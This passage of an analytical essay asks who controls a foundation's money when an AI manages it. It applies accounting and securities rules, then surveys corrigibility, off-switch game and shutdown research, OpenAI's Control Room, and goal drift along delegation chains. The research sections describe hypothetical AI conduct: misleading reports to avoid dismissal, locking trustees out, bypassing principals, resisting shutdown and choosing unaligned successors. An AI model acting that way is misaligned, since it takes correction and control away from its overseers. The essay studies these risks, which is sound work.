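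Under IFRS 10, an agent is a party whose main task is to act on behalf of and for the benefit of someone else, the principal. An agent does not control what it manages, and the principal must treat the decision rights it has delegated to the agent as its own. Even if a manager acting as an agent chose every share, accountants would attribute those choices to the principal. This is probably the closest that professional practice comes to the wishes tally.

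To decide whether a fund manager is an agent or a principal, accountants consider how much discretion the manager has, what rights others have over it, how it is paid and how much of its own money is in the fund. They don't try to establish its motives. A manager who takes a large part of the profits is more likely to be a principal. These are reasonable signs for human managers, whose interests often conflict with their clients' over money. They would probably not reveal the conflict in version D, because that AI wants vaccine research and has no use for a bonus. By these measures, it could look like an ideal agent.

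If a single party has a substantive right to remove the manager without cause, that alone makes the manager an agent. The more parties that have to act together to use the right, the less weight it carries. In versions A and D, the foundation is a single party, even though its trustees vote on what it does. Both AIs are therefore agents, and the foundation controls the money.

The foundation's removal right counts even if the foundation is unlikely to use it. In one of the standard's examples, an investor with 40% of the votes also has a contractual right to appoint and remove the managers. That right is enough to give the investor power, and accountants must disregard how likely the investor is to exercise it. Trustees who approve every grant unread would therefore have as much control as trustees who investigate each one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this test counts formal authority and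 leaves out much of what determines real authority. Still, a removal right counts only if its holder could use it in practice, and whether the trustees could do so depends partly on whether the AI would comply.

### A fund with one investor

B and C are harder because the AI looks like an agent but the board cannot remove it. Accountants have been debating a similar arrangement between humans. The IFRS Interpretations Committee (2026), which answers questions about how to apply the IASB's standards, received a request about a fund that had attracted only one investor.

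The investor held 99.99% of the fund and the manager 0.01%. The manager had designed the fund and made all the important decisions, including what to buy and sell, whom to appoint and how much to borrow. It received a normal market fee and was assumed in the request to be an agent. The investor could remove the manager only for cause, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could not withdraw its money until the fund's fixed term ended.

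The request asked whether the investor had automatically delegated its decision rights to the manager. If so, it would have to treat the manager's powers as its own and consolidate the fund. A staff paper, the IFRS Foundation's *Control Assessment for a Single-investor Fund* (2026), sets out two views that accountants had taken:

- **View 1:** The investor does not control the fund. It cannot make the decisions and never had any decision rights to delegate, so it does not consolidate the fund, although it has to disclose the relevant facts and judgements.
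- **View 2:** The investor controls the fund. The manager is its agent, so the investor must be the principal, and everything the manager decides counts as the investor's decision.

The staff rejected View 2, which treats the investor as the principal. They argued that an investor can delegate authority only if it first had that authority, perhaps because it helped to design the fund or kept a right to remove the manager without cause. This investor had done neither, and had bought into an arrangement that somebody else had made. View 2 is still attractive because, if the manager is working for somebody, the only other party with money in the fund seems to be the principal.

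The staff also pointed out that the investor would probably have power if it could dismiss the manager on its own, or if it could force the fund to close by withdrawing its money. A right to withdraw might therefore count as much as a right to dismiss, provided that using it left the agent with nothing to manage.

*IFRIC Update June 2026* (IFRS Interpretations Committee, 2026) reports the committee's tentative decision, from its meeting on 16–17 June 2026, that being a fund's only other investor does not by itself mean that the investor has delegated its authority to the manager. The investor must assess all the requirements for control, and the committee saw no need to change the standard. Comments on the draft decision closed on 9 September. BDO's *September 2026 IFRIC agenda available* (2026) lists a different question about IFRS 10 for the meeting of 15–16 September, and the committee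 appears not to have made a final decision on the fund by early December.

The committee rejected only the automatic step in View 2 and did not say that the investor lacks control. Twelve accounting firms, standard-setters and companies answered further questions for a second staff paper, the IFRS Foundation's *Control Assessment for a Single-investor Fund (IFRS 10)* (2026). Most confirmed that some investors in this position consolidate the fund and others don't, but they disagreed about why. One national standard-setter blamed differences in judgement about very similar funds, including how much it matters who designed the fund. An accounting firm thought IFRS 10 was unclear about how an investor should treat decision rights that an agent holds.

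Like this investor, C's trustees receive faithful service from a manager they cannot dismiss. They have even fewer rights, since they can't remove the AI for misconduct and its appointment has no fixed term. But the billion was theirs to direct before they handed it over, and they chose the AI and wrote its mandate, so the staff's argument that one can delegate only what one had doesn't count against them. If the trustees delegated all their decision rights to an agent, IFRS 10 requires them to treat those rights as their own, and the foundation would control the money.

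The argument against treating C's trustees as controlling the fund is that power under IFRS 10 requires a current ability to direct it, and that helping to design a fund is not sufficient for control. The trustees had that ability on the day they signed, but they have no right that gives it to them now. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a single act of delegation could leave a principal in control for ever, even if it had no right to change anything afterwards. But neither the standard nor the tentative decision clearly settles a case like theirs.

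In Version B, the board's original plan already determines much of what the AI does. IFRS 10 allows for entities that run on a fixed plan, such as a company that only collects payments on debts. The only important decision is what to do if a debtor defaults, so whoever can make that decision has power, even if nobody has defaulted yet. B's plan to pay for malaria treatment might also run for years without a real choice. If a new vaccine then made most treatment unnecessary, the AI would have to decide what the original board would have wanted, so the plan doesn't leave the trustees with the important decisions either.

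### When neither party is in control

If View 1 is right, the manager does not control the fund because the manager is an agent, and the investor does not control it because the investor has no power over it, so neither consolidates the fund. B and C could have the same result, with neither the foundation nor its AI controlling the billion dollars.

The manager's good behaviour contributes to this result. If the manager took a large part of the profits for itself, accountants might conclude that it was acting as a principal, and control would pass to it. The investor's right to remove the manager for cause is what IFRS 10 calls a protective right, and an investor with only protective rights has no power. But under a 2013 decision included with the standard, accountants must reassess who controls a borrower if it breaks a condition of its loan and the lender gains new rights, although the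 answer may stay the same. By the same reasoning, the single investor might gain control once the manager had done something bad enough to justify dismissal, but not while the manager served it faithfully.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 13d-3 | Board and AI, if dismissal takes no more than 60 days | AI | AI | Board and AI, if dismissal takes no more than 60 days |
| FTC staff on revocable powers | Board | Not settled | Not settled | Board |
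| IFRS 10 | Board | Possibly neither | Possibly neither | Board |

The board counts as a controller in A and D under every rule, as the modest version of Pettit's non-domination test also implied. This is probably because an accountant or judge can find a removal right in a contract but has no direct way to check a manager's motives. Similarly, the trustees know what their contract allows but can only estimate how loyal their AI is.

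A tally based on removal rights would have three totals instead of two. In the invented figures from the start, humans direct 10% of resources, faithful AI agents direct 89%, and AI systems with aims of their own direct 1%. Suppose humans could dismiss the agents that manage 60 of the 89 points, but not the other agents or the AI systems with their own aims. The human share would then be 70%, compared with 10% on the decision tally and 99% on the wishes tally. The AI share would be 1%, and the remaining 29% would be under nobody's control.

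When accountants find that no investor controls a company, they often mean only that no single investor does. In another of the standard's examples, the largest shareholder has 45% of the votes and two others have 26% each, so the two can outvote the largest together. People still run that company between them. In version C, the AI makes every decision, and no other humans hold the control that the trustees have lost. Adding the 29% to either the human or the AI total would hide this, so it's better to report it separately.

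### How far the rules carry over

These rules serve different purposes, so the same party can control something under one rule and not under another. Rule 13d-3 determines who must disclose a stake, section 16(b) determines who must repay a profit, the FTC's rules determine who must notify a merger, and IFRS 10 determines whose accounts include a fund. The Second Circuit read section 16(b) narrowly because liability without fault is harsh, which has no bearing on who directs a fund's money. A finding of "no beneficial owner" in such a case is therefore weak evidence that humans have lost control.

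The rules also divide control among people and organisations. The law does not currently treat an AI as a person, so where a rule would assign control to the AI in B or C, a court would probably look for the company that operates it. If that company could redirect the AI, humans would still control the money, but they would be the company's managers instead of the trustees. If the company couldn't redirect it either, the court might still hold the company responsible because somebody has to answer for the loss, but that wouldn't give the company any power over the AI.

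The sixty-day limit in Rule 13d-3 is the part of the rule that fits AI agents least well. A human adviser can do plenty of damage in two months, but an AI agent can place an order or make a payment within seconds. Suppose the trustees in version A give sixty days' notice, and the AI keeps its full authority until the notice expires. If it can pay out at most $1 million a day, they will get back at least $940 million, leaving aside investment losses. If it can pay out $10 million a day, they may get back only $400 million. With no daily limit, it could give away the whole billion the same day, and the rule would have treated the trustees as beneficial owners of the money until it was gone.

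A better measure of the human share of control would be how much the principal could recover if it acted today. That amount depends on the notice period and on how fast the agent can spend, and a board can change both. It could keep the sixty days' notice for ending the contract but require the AI to stop all payments as soon as notice arrives. The board also has to allow for the time it takes to notice a problem. Trustees who meet once a quarter might take three months to discover one, and at $10 million a day the AI could have spent about $900 million by then, even if the trustees could dismiss it instantly.

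## Whether an AI delegate can be corrected or dismissed

Trustees who spot a problem and give notice at once can recover the money only if the AI stops when they tell it to. Even a loyal AI might not stop. Christiano, for example, describes an aligned but not corrigible AI that disempowers its user in the short term to serve the user's long-term values.

The trustees can have a right to dismiss the AI without being able to do so, and the reverse is also possible. In version A, they might hold a valid contract and a court order while the AI, which controls the passwords, carries on. In version C, the contract might forbid dismissal, yet the AI might hand back the money if the trustees asked. They would then be able to dismiss it only for as long as it stayed willing to comply.

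### What corrigibility requires

The usual definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible AI must at least:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the damage
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

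In the foundation's case, the trustees take the programmers' place. An AI that would leave as soon as they voted to dismiss it would still not be corrigible if it had manipulated them into not holding the vote. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) covers both obedience and manipulation by defining a corrigible AI as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

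Christiano, who uses "corrigibility" more broadly, has suggested that it implies alignment but not the other way round. Under the four-part definition, neither implies the other. D's AI would be corrigible if it told the trustees about its vaccine project and left when they dismissed it.

Corrigibility is hard to build because an AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to run. For example, an AI that wants to prevent malaria can prevent more of it if it isn't dismissed. Soares and colleagues considered rewarding the AI, by the measure of its own goals, for shutting down when told to. They found that the size of the reward has to be exactly right, because the AI would resist shutdown if the reward were too small and try to cause it if the reward were too large.

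Suppose the AI values staying in charge of the foundation at 100 points and sees a 10% chance of dismissal. A misleading report would cut that chance to 5% but make the foundation run slightly worse, reducing the value of staying to 99 points. By Soares and colleagues' formula, the AI will write the misleading report if it gets fewer than 81 points for leaving. Giving the AI too many points for leaving causes the opposite problem. If an outrageous grant would raise the chance of dismissal to 15% and also reduce the value of staying to 99 points, the AI will make the grant whenever it gets more than 117 points for leaving.

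At exactly 100 points, the AI is indifferent between staying and being dismissed. It then won't give up anything to prevent its dismissal, but it also has no reason to repair a broken dismissal procedure. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines how to give an AI an incentive to keep its off switch working. In the game, an AI considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

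Let U be what the action is worth to the human, with 0 for switching off. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Acting at once is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the AI's other choices, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

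Suppose the foundation's AI is considering a grant that has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the trustees and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, the latter if they have a strong objection to the grantee that the AI doesn't know about. Making the grant without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the trustees will stop the grant if they object. The AI therefore gains 4 by leaving the trustees able to stop the grant.

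This gain shrinks as the AI becomes more confident that the trustees won't object. If it puts the chance of an objection at 1% instead of 20%, the gain from asking is only 0.2, and if it is certain they won't object, the gain is zero.

The gain also depends on the trustees' judgement. If they err with probability e, whether the grant is good or bad, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which equals the 4 that the AI gets by acting alone when e = 1/3. If they err more often, the AI serves them better by ignoring them. An AI that puts the chance of an objection at only 1% will ignore them if they err more than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

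Real overseers often approve too much. Suppose the trustees approve 97% of good grants and 86% of bad ones, which are roughly the rates at which people approved Claude Code's requests and the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. When the chance of an objection is 20%, asking is then worth about 4.3, so the AI still has a slight reason to ask. When the chance is 1%, asking is worth 9.4 and acting alone 9.7, so even a loyal AI has a reason to stop consulting a board that approves most bad grants.

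Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

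### When a loyal AI has no reason to ask

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose aims it shares.

In their example, an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the AI always asks permission, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI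 runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

Garber and colleagues also proved that if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. The foundation's AI has compared 4,000 clinics, and it learns nothing from the trustees' opinion of a clinic they haven't heard of. The trustees probably know something about their own wishes that the AI doesn't, so it has a reason to ask them to choose between malaria and schools. But this reason weakens as the AI gets better at predicting what they want. Keeping the trustees better informed may not help, because Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human leads the AI to defer less.

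An AI that wants to learn from its principal may also doubt what it hears. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an assistant that thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the assistant does better to book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of the user's answers. Neth adds that an AI designed to give extra weight to worst cases may avoid information altogether, because evidence can mislead.

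An AI with other sources of information might also disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. For example, the foundation's AI could lock the trustees out for a month while it read their old emails to find out whether they would object.

Soares and colleagues had raised a deeper objection before the game was published. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might be very uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and want to find out, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging them, because its uncertainty covers only questions within the goal it was given. Ryan Carey later made a related point about the off-switch game. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, an AI that starts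 with wrong assumptions about a person's values or rationality can remain incorrigible even though it is designed to learn from her.

In Version B, for example, the AI may be unsure what the board wanted on day one and may study the old minutes to find out. But it doesn't treat the board's orders today as evidence of what the board wanted then, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to obey them.

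In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts it or oversees it. Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI benefits from acting instead of asking, doing so can't harm the human, provided that the two have closely linked incentives and the human gains nothing from merely being asked. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same reward, but then the result is trivial. If their rewards can differ slightly at each step, the differences can add up. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the bound on the human's loss is 400 times the largest deviation from the shared reward in a single step.

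One experiment tested the idea on a simulated 15-by-15 grid. After an agent had been trained to cross the grid, a quarter of the open squares were declared off limits. The agent then learned when to ask, while a second program, playing the human, learned when to oversee. The agent stopped entering forbidden squares, even though the simulated human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Its route became longer, however.

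In this design, however, human oversight has no effect unless the AI asks. If the foundation's AI makes a grant without asking, the trustees can't stop it, even if they are watching. This design is closer to a considerate AI in version C than to version A.

Helpfulness alone doesn't seem enough to keep a capable AI correctable, since in all these models a loyal AI may bypass its principal when it expects to serve her better that way. The alternative is an AI that stops because its principal told it to. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an AI that prefers staying on to being shut down will reliably try to prevent the shutdown, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for AI with incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options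 unranked.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies to Thornley with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing, but its preference changes once its owner has spoken. An AI might similarly want to keep running the foundation unless the trustees tell it to stop. Training could produce such an AI by rewarding deference directly. *The Veto Variable* describes this mechanism as plausible and attributes it to Christiano.

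According to Thorstad's summary of the evidence, some models resist shutdown in some situations, but they usually comply when given clear instructions. He thinks this falls far short of showing that people couldn't shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. He also warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can make models perform much worse. The trustees might accept worse grants from an AI they could reliably dismiss, but they would need to know how much worse the grants would be.

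### From a right to an ability

People can lose control even if the AI never resists. Overman and Bayati borrow a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active loss of control, in which an AI subverts human commands, and passive loss, in which people trust it too much or can't keep up with its decisions. The sixty-day test in US securities law would miss passive loss because the test depends on what the contract allows.

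To dismiss the AI in version A, the trustees have to notice that something is wrong, agree to act, get the AI to stop, and find someone else to run the foundation. If each step works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole dismissal works only 66% of the time.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across its research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. Monitoring software sends the system the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from a model, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse the request. The delay comes from a cache in this permission check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If the system fails or someone tampers with it,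 the servers refuse requests by default.

This kind of recall doesn't depend on the model's corrigibility, because the servers stop producing its output whether or not it cooperates. It works only if the model runs solely on servers that the system controls. If the foundation's AI paid out a steady $10 million a day, it would spend only about $4,000 in 35 seconds, but it could also send the entire billion in a single order.

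The 35 seconds run from the decision to intervene, whether by a person or a monitoring program, and exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reason to review its procedures after an alert failed to produce the expected stop. The figure applies to research jobs, whereas OpenAI's public services run on a separate system with its own emergency procedures. The power to stop these jobs belongs to OpenAI, so trustees whose AI ran on its models would have to rely on their own controls or persuade the company to act. Halting the output wouldn't recover money already paid or cancel contracts already signed, and someone would still have to choose next month's grants.

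That last problem grows with time, because people lose skills they don't use. Suppose a year of well-chosen grants is worth $50 million to the trustees, and they let their programme officers go when the AI took over. If they dismissed the AI, new staff would need two years to learn the job and would achieve half as much in the meantime, so switching would cost $50 million. Trustees who look ten years ahead would therefore tolerate an AI that wasted up to $5 million a year. If the new staff needed five years, switching would cost $125 million, and the trustees would tolerate $12.5 million of waste a year, a quarter of what the grants are worth. A's AI wouldn't exploit this, but D's could fund its own project up to that limit with little risk of dismissal, even if the trustees saw what it was doing.

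A second AI on standby would make switching much easier. The trustees could then dismiss either AI, but they would still need one. The same could happen to a whole society. If every foundation, pension fund and ministry had let its staff go, each could quickly change its AI, but they couldn't all go back to human managers, because too few people would know how to do the work. Adding up the delegations that principals could revoke one at a time would therefore overstate how much humans could take back at once.

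The trustees can test whether they are able to dismiss the AI by suspending it for one month a year. If people did its work half as well during that month, the drill would cost about $2 million a year. The trustees would learn whether the passwords work and whether anyone still knows how to choose a clinic. They would learn less about the AI than about the people, because a disloyal AI might step aside for a month if it knew it would be back.

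### Should people be able to give up the right to revoke?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, says that Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows. But it treats giving them high-stakes power that people can't take back as a substantially further step that calls for extreme caution, and Anthropic wants to avoid taking it for now wherever possible. By this standard, the trustees could reasonably let A's AI make more and more of the grants, but they should be very reluctant to sign C's contract, even if the AI would make the same grants under both arrangements.

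A public dispute in November 2026 was partly about this question. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report. Amodei told Newsweek that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

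Amodei's distinction explains why few people feel they have surrendered anything to a self-driving taxi, but it concerns what the AI decides, not whether people can take the decision back. A city would have less control over an AI that sets its bus timetables under a contract nobody can end than over one that drafts a budget the council is free to reject, even though the first AI is only completing a task. The foundation's AI also completes a task for the trustees, but a village whose only clinic depends on the foundation's grants might well feel governed by that AI.

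The main argument for keeping delegations revocable is that trustees can give up the right to dismiss their AI later, but can't get it back once they have. If there is a 1% chance that the AI's loyalty fails completely, and they could have dismissed it in time, giving up the right costs them $10 million on average. Nobody can yet measure an AI's loyalty well enough to show that the chance is much smaller. A permanent grant of power also binds future trustees, who never agreed to it.

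The case for letting people make binding delegations is better than it may sound. People often bind themselves for good reasons, as donors do when they put money into an irrevocable trust. If trustees expect a corrupt government to threaten them until they redirect the money to its friends, there is much less to gain from threatening them when nobody can dismiss or instruct the AI. A binding delegation could also reassure a manufacturer that will build a vaccine factory only if it is sure that the foundation will keep buying for ten years. The off-switch game supplies another reason, because a board that errs often enough gets worse results with a veto than without one. Finally, a woman who may spend, give away or gamble her money seems to have slightly less control over it if she may not also entrust it permanently to an AI.

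Some of these aims don't require an AI that nobody can dismiss. The manufacturer needs only one contract that the foundation can't cancel, and it shouldn't matter who manages the rest of the money. The trustees could protect themselves from threats by sharing the right to dismiss the AI among people in several countries. Human commitments also usually leave some way out. For example, courts can alter many charitable trusts, and legislatures can change the laws that protect central banks.

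The argument from threats is the hardest to answer, because the person who holds the right to revoke is sometimes the danger. A country might be safer if a would-be dictator could not dismiss or redirect the AI systems that run its police. But this is an argument for denying that power to one man, and requiring courts and parliament to agree would do that without denying it to everyone else.

As a compromise, the trustees could give up the right to dismiss their AI for a fixed term. If the term were ten years, the manufacturer could build its factory, and the foundation would be like version C until the term ended and like version A afterwards, provided that the AI then gave the money back. An estimate of the human share of control should state when such rights return, because asking only whether the trustees can dismiss the AI today does not distinguish a term of ten months from one of ten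 centuries.

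## How loyalty changes along chains of delegation

Trustees who can dismiss their AI at will may still have no dealings with the agent that spends the money. An AI with 4,000 clinics to compare will probably delegate parts of the work to other agents, which may delegate parts of theirs in turn. This sub-delegation can cause loyalty drift, a growing gap between what the trustees want and what agents further along the chain pursue. Suppose the trustees want fewer children to die. Their AI instructs a regional agent to protect as many children as possible from malaria, and the regional agent instructs a purchasing agent to buy as many bed nets as the budget allows. Each agent follows its instructions, but the purchasing agent buys cheap nets that tear within months.

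Chains also form over time, when an AI builds or chooses its own successor. In ten years, the fifth successor of the AI the trustees appointed might be running the foundation. An agent that hands out a subtask can check the result and take the task back, but an AI that chooses a successor usually hands over the whole job and stops running, so any later correction has to come from people or other AI systems.

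### Losses that multiply

In the simplest model, each step in a chain preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε (epsilon). If the steps are independent and nobody ever makes good a loss, the probability that the intent survives k steps is

(1 − ε)^k

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example of a chain that loses 3% at each step (ε = 0.03). The total loss is 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is only an illustration, since they list how such losses compound along real chains of agents as an open research question.

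Critch used the same arithmetic in his argument with Christiano about degrees of alignment. His example was 0.9999^(10⁶), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero.

This calculation applies only if each step starts from where the last one ended. If the foundation's AI makes a million separate grants and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 100 will go wrong and the rest will be unaffected. But if each decision sets the aim for the next, a single error carries over into everything that follows. The damage from errors therefore depends largely on how often agents go back to what the trustees originally wanted.

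In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson used this idea to explain why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, only the workers at the bottom of a hierarchy produce anything, and a fraction ε of what managers intend is lost at each level. If every manager has s subordinates, adding a level multiplies the number of workers by s but the useful work by only s(1 − ε). The wage bill grows faster than the output, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in. AI agents are much cheaper than employees, which suggests that their hierarchies could grow a good deal deeper before another level would lose money.

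Agents also tend to appoint several others at once, so the chain becomes a tree. Suppose the foundation's AI appoints five agents, each of them appoints five more, and so on until there are four levels below the AI. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 agents, 80% of them at the bottom, four steps from the AI. With ε = 0.03, the expected loyalty of a bottom agent is 88.5%, and the mean over all 780 is about 89%. Adding a level lowers the mean almost to the expected loyalty of the new bottom level, because most of the agents are at that level.

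Losses in a tree also come in clumps. If one of the five agents at the top is disloyal and nobody repairs the damage, its whole branch of 156 agents, a fifth of the total, is lost. There is a 14% chance that this happens to at least one of the five. A disloyal agent at the bottom affects only itself, so if the trustees have time to check only a few agents, they should check the top five.

### When later steps repair earlier ones

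The assumption that nobody ever makes good a loss is a strong one. The purchasing agent might look up what the trustees originally asked for and buy sturdier nets than the regional agent ordered. An auditor might notice the torn nets. Suppose that each step turns loyalty into disloyalty with probability ε, as before, but also turns disloyalty back into loyalty with probability r. If L is the probability of loyalty at one step, then at the next step it is

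(1 − ε)L + r(1 − L)

Loyalty stops changing when the losses, εL, equal the repairs, r(1 − L), which happens at L = r/(r + ε). With ε = 0.03 and r = 0.27, loyalty settles at 90% and stays there however long the chain grows.

| Steps | Loyalty without repair | Loyalty with r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 90.3% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 90.0% |

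Loyalty in a short chain depends almost entirely on the loss rate ε, and repair makes little difference. In a long chain, only the ratio of the repair rate r to ε matters. With Critch's ε of 0.0001, loyalty after a million steps is practically zero if r is zero, but 99.96% if r is 0.27.

An agent can repair an error only if it has something to compare the work with. A purchasing agent told only to "buy as many nets as the budget allows" cannot tell that the trustees would have preferred fewer, stronger ones. The agent must also be willing to make the repair, and a disloyal agent has no reason to correct its own subordinates. So r is likely to be high for honest misunderstandings and low for real disloyalty.

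### Do successors cost loyalty once or every time?

Researchers disagree about whether alignment would survive a long line of successors. In an online exchange about how people might gradually lose power to AI systems, the AI researcher David Krueger described an intent-aligned AI that offers to build its user a successor. The AI thinks the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but says an aligned successor will make the user win. Krueger expected people to accept such offers, largely because of competition.

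Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted that AI systems might fail to align their successors, but thought this would be a "one time hair cut". He thought they mainly disagreed because Krueger expected keeping AI aligned to require perpetual sacrifices, whereas Greenblatt believed a one-time sacrifice would let people make progress.

If every successor has a 10% chance of being unaligned and nothing is ever repaired, the chance that the line is still aligned is 59% after five successors and 35% after ten. This is roughly what a loss that recurs at every step implies. In the repair model, a 10% loss that happens only once requires r = 0.9, meaning that an unaligned AI would be followed by an aligned one nine times out of ten. Loyalty then drops to 90% at the first step and stays there. That rate of repair is plausible if people build each successor afresh and choose it themselves,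 but hard to believe if the unaligned AI builds it, since it would presumably prefer a successor that shared its aims.

A one-time loss could also arise if the risk fell with each generation, which seems closer to what Greenblatt had in mind. An aligned AI wants its successor to be aligned, and if it is better at alignment research than the people who built it, its successor should be more likely to be aligned than it was. If the first successor has a 10% chance of being unaligned, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the chance that the whole line stays aligned never falls below about 81%, even without repair. Greenblatt also described a basin in which imperfectly aligned AI systems try to keep humans in power and to align themselves better. In the model, this claim means that r is high for AI systems with small faults, even if it is close to zero for those that have turned against their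 principals.

A single loss can still be large. Greenblatt guessed that a developer who used a month's delay to work on safety might have a 50% chance of solving alignment or reaching such a basin. If a line of successors starts with those odds and no further alignment is lost, it still has only a 50% chance of being aligned.

Krueger's strongest point is that alignment may be much easier to achieve than to verify. He expected high-quality assurance to remain extremely costly even if alignment were solved, so people would still be tempted to skip it. The temptation would return with each successor, so ε would depend on people's impatience as well as the quality of alignment methods. But an aligned AI could do much of the checking itself, and people would only have to check the first one, which need not be much smarter than they are. That works if every AI in the line is aligned when it checks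 the next, but a misaligned one could approve a successor of its own choosing, and people might be unable to tell.

An AI in Krueger's example can make the offer without being disloyal, because it states the odds honestly and does what its user decides. If the foundation's trustees accepted, the decision to take a 10% chance of losing the whole billion would be entirely theirs. If the gamble failed, it would still be odd to describe the money as human-controlled.

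### Drift in messages, tasks and training data

No experiment has followed a long line of capable successors, but several have measured what happens when agents pass information or work to each other. The simplest kind of loss occurs when a message is relayed. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), on how AI agents relay information, cites a study in which the accuracy of delegation fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, an average loss of about a quarter per stage and far more than 3%. In the paper's own tests, which used short briefs built from twelve invented facts, giving the strongest models more to think about at each relay raised the cost of generating messages by 24–53% but changed accuracy by no more than 1.8 points. The size of ε seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

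*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measured distortion in chains of 10 to 60 steps in which a model used external tools. Distortion grew steadily, by about 0.5 per step on the study's own scale, and individual chains stayed close to this trend. The measure adds up the distortion from each step, so the result is stronger evidence that the losses are regular than that they cannot be repaired. The study used models such as Qwen2-7B, which is small and now old.

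An agent can also drift from its goal without delegating any work. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents that were given one goal in their instructions and then pressured to pursue a different one. All of them drifted to some degree. They drifted more if they had first spent a long time on an intermediate goal, and less if the instructions stated the main goal forcefully.

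Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and then replaced one agent with another. In the test, an AI manages a fictional hedge fund's portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while receiving news and stakeholder messages that urge it to cut emissions. Its drift score is 0 if it invests all the money as instructed and 1 if it invests none of it that way. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model scored at or very near 0.

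Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, gave newer models the full record, and had them take over for the next ten steps. The instructions were still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, adopted the older model's drift and usually made it worse. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely.

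These results suggest that r differed widely among models with roughly the same ε. Tested alone, the agents would have seemed equally reliable, since none of the newer ones drifted until it inherited a bad record. Menon and colleagues also found that how strictly a model put its original instructions above later ones did not reliably predict whether it would resist inherited drift.

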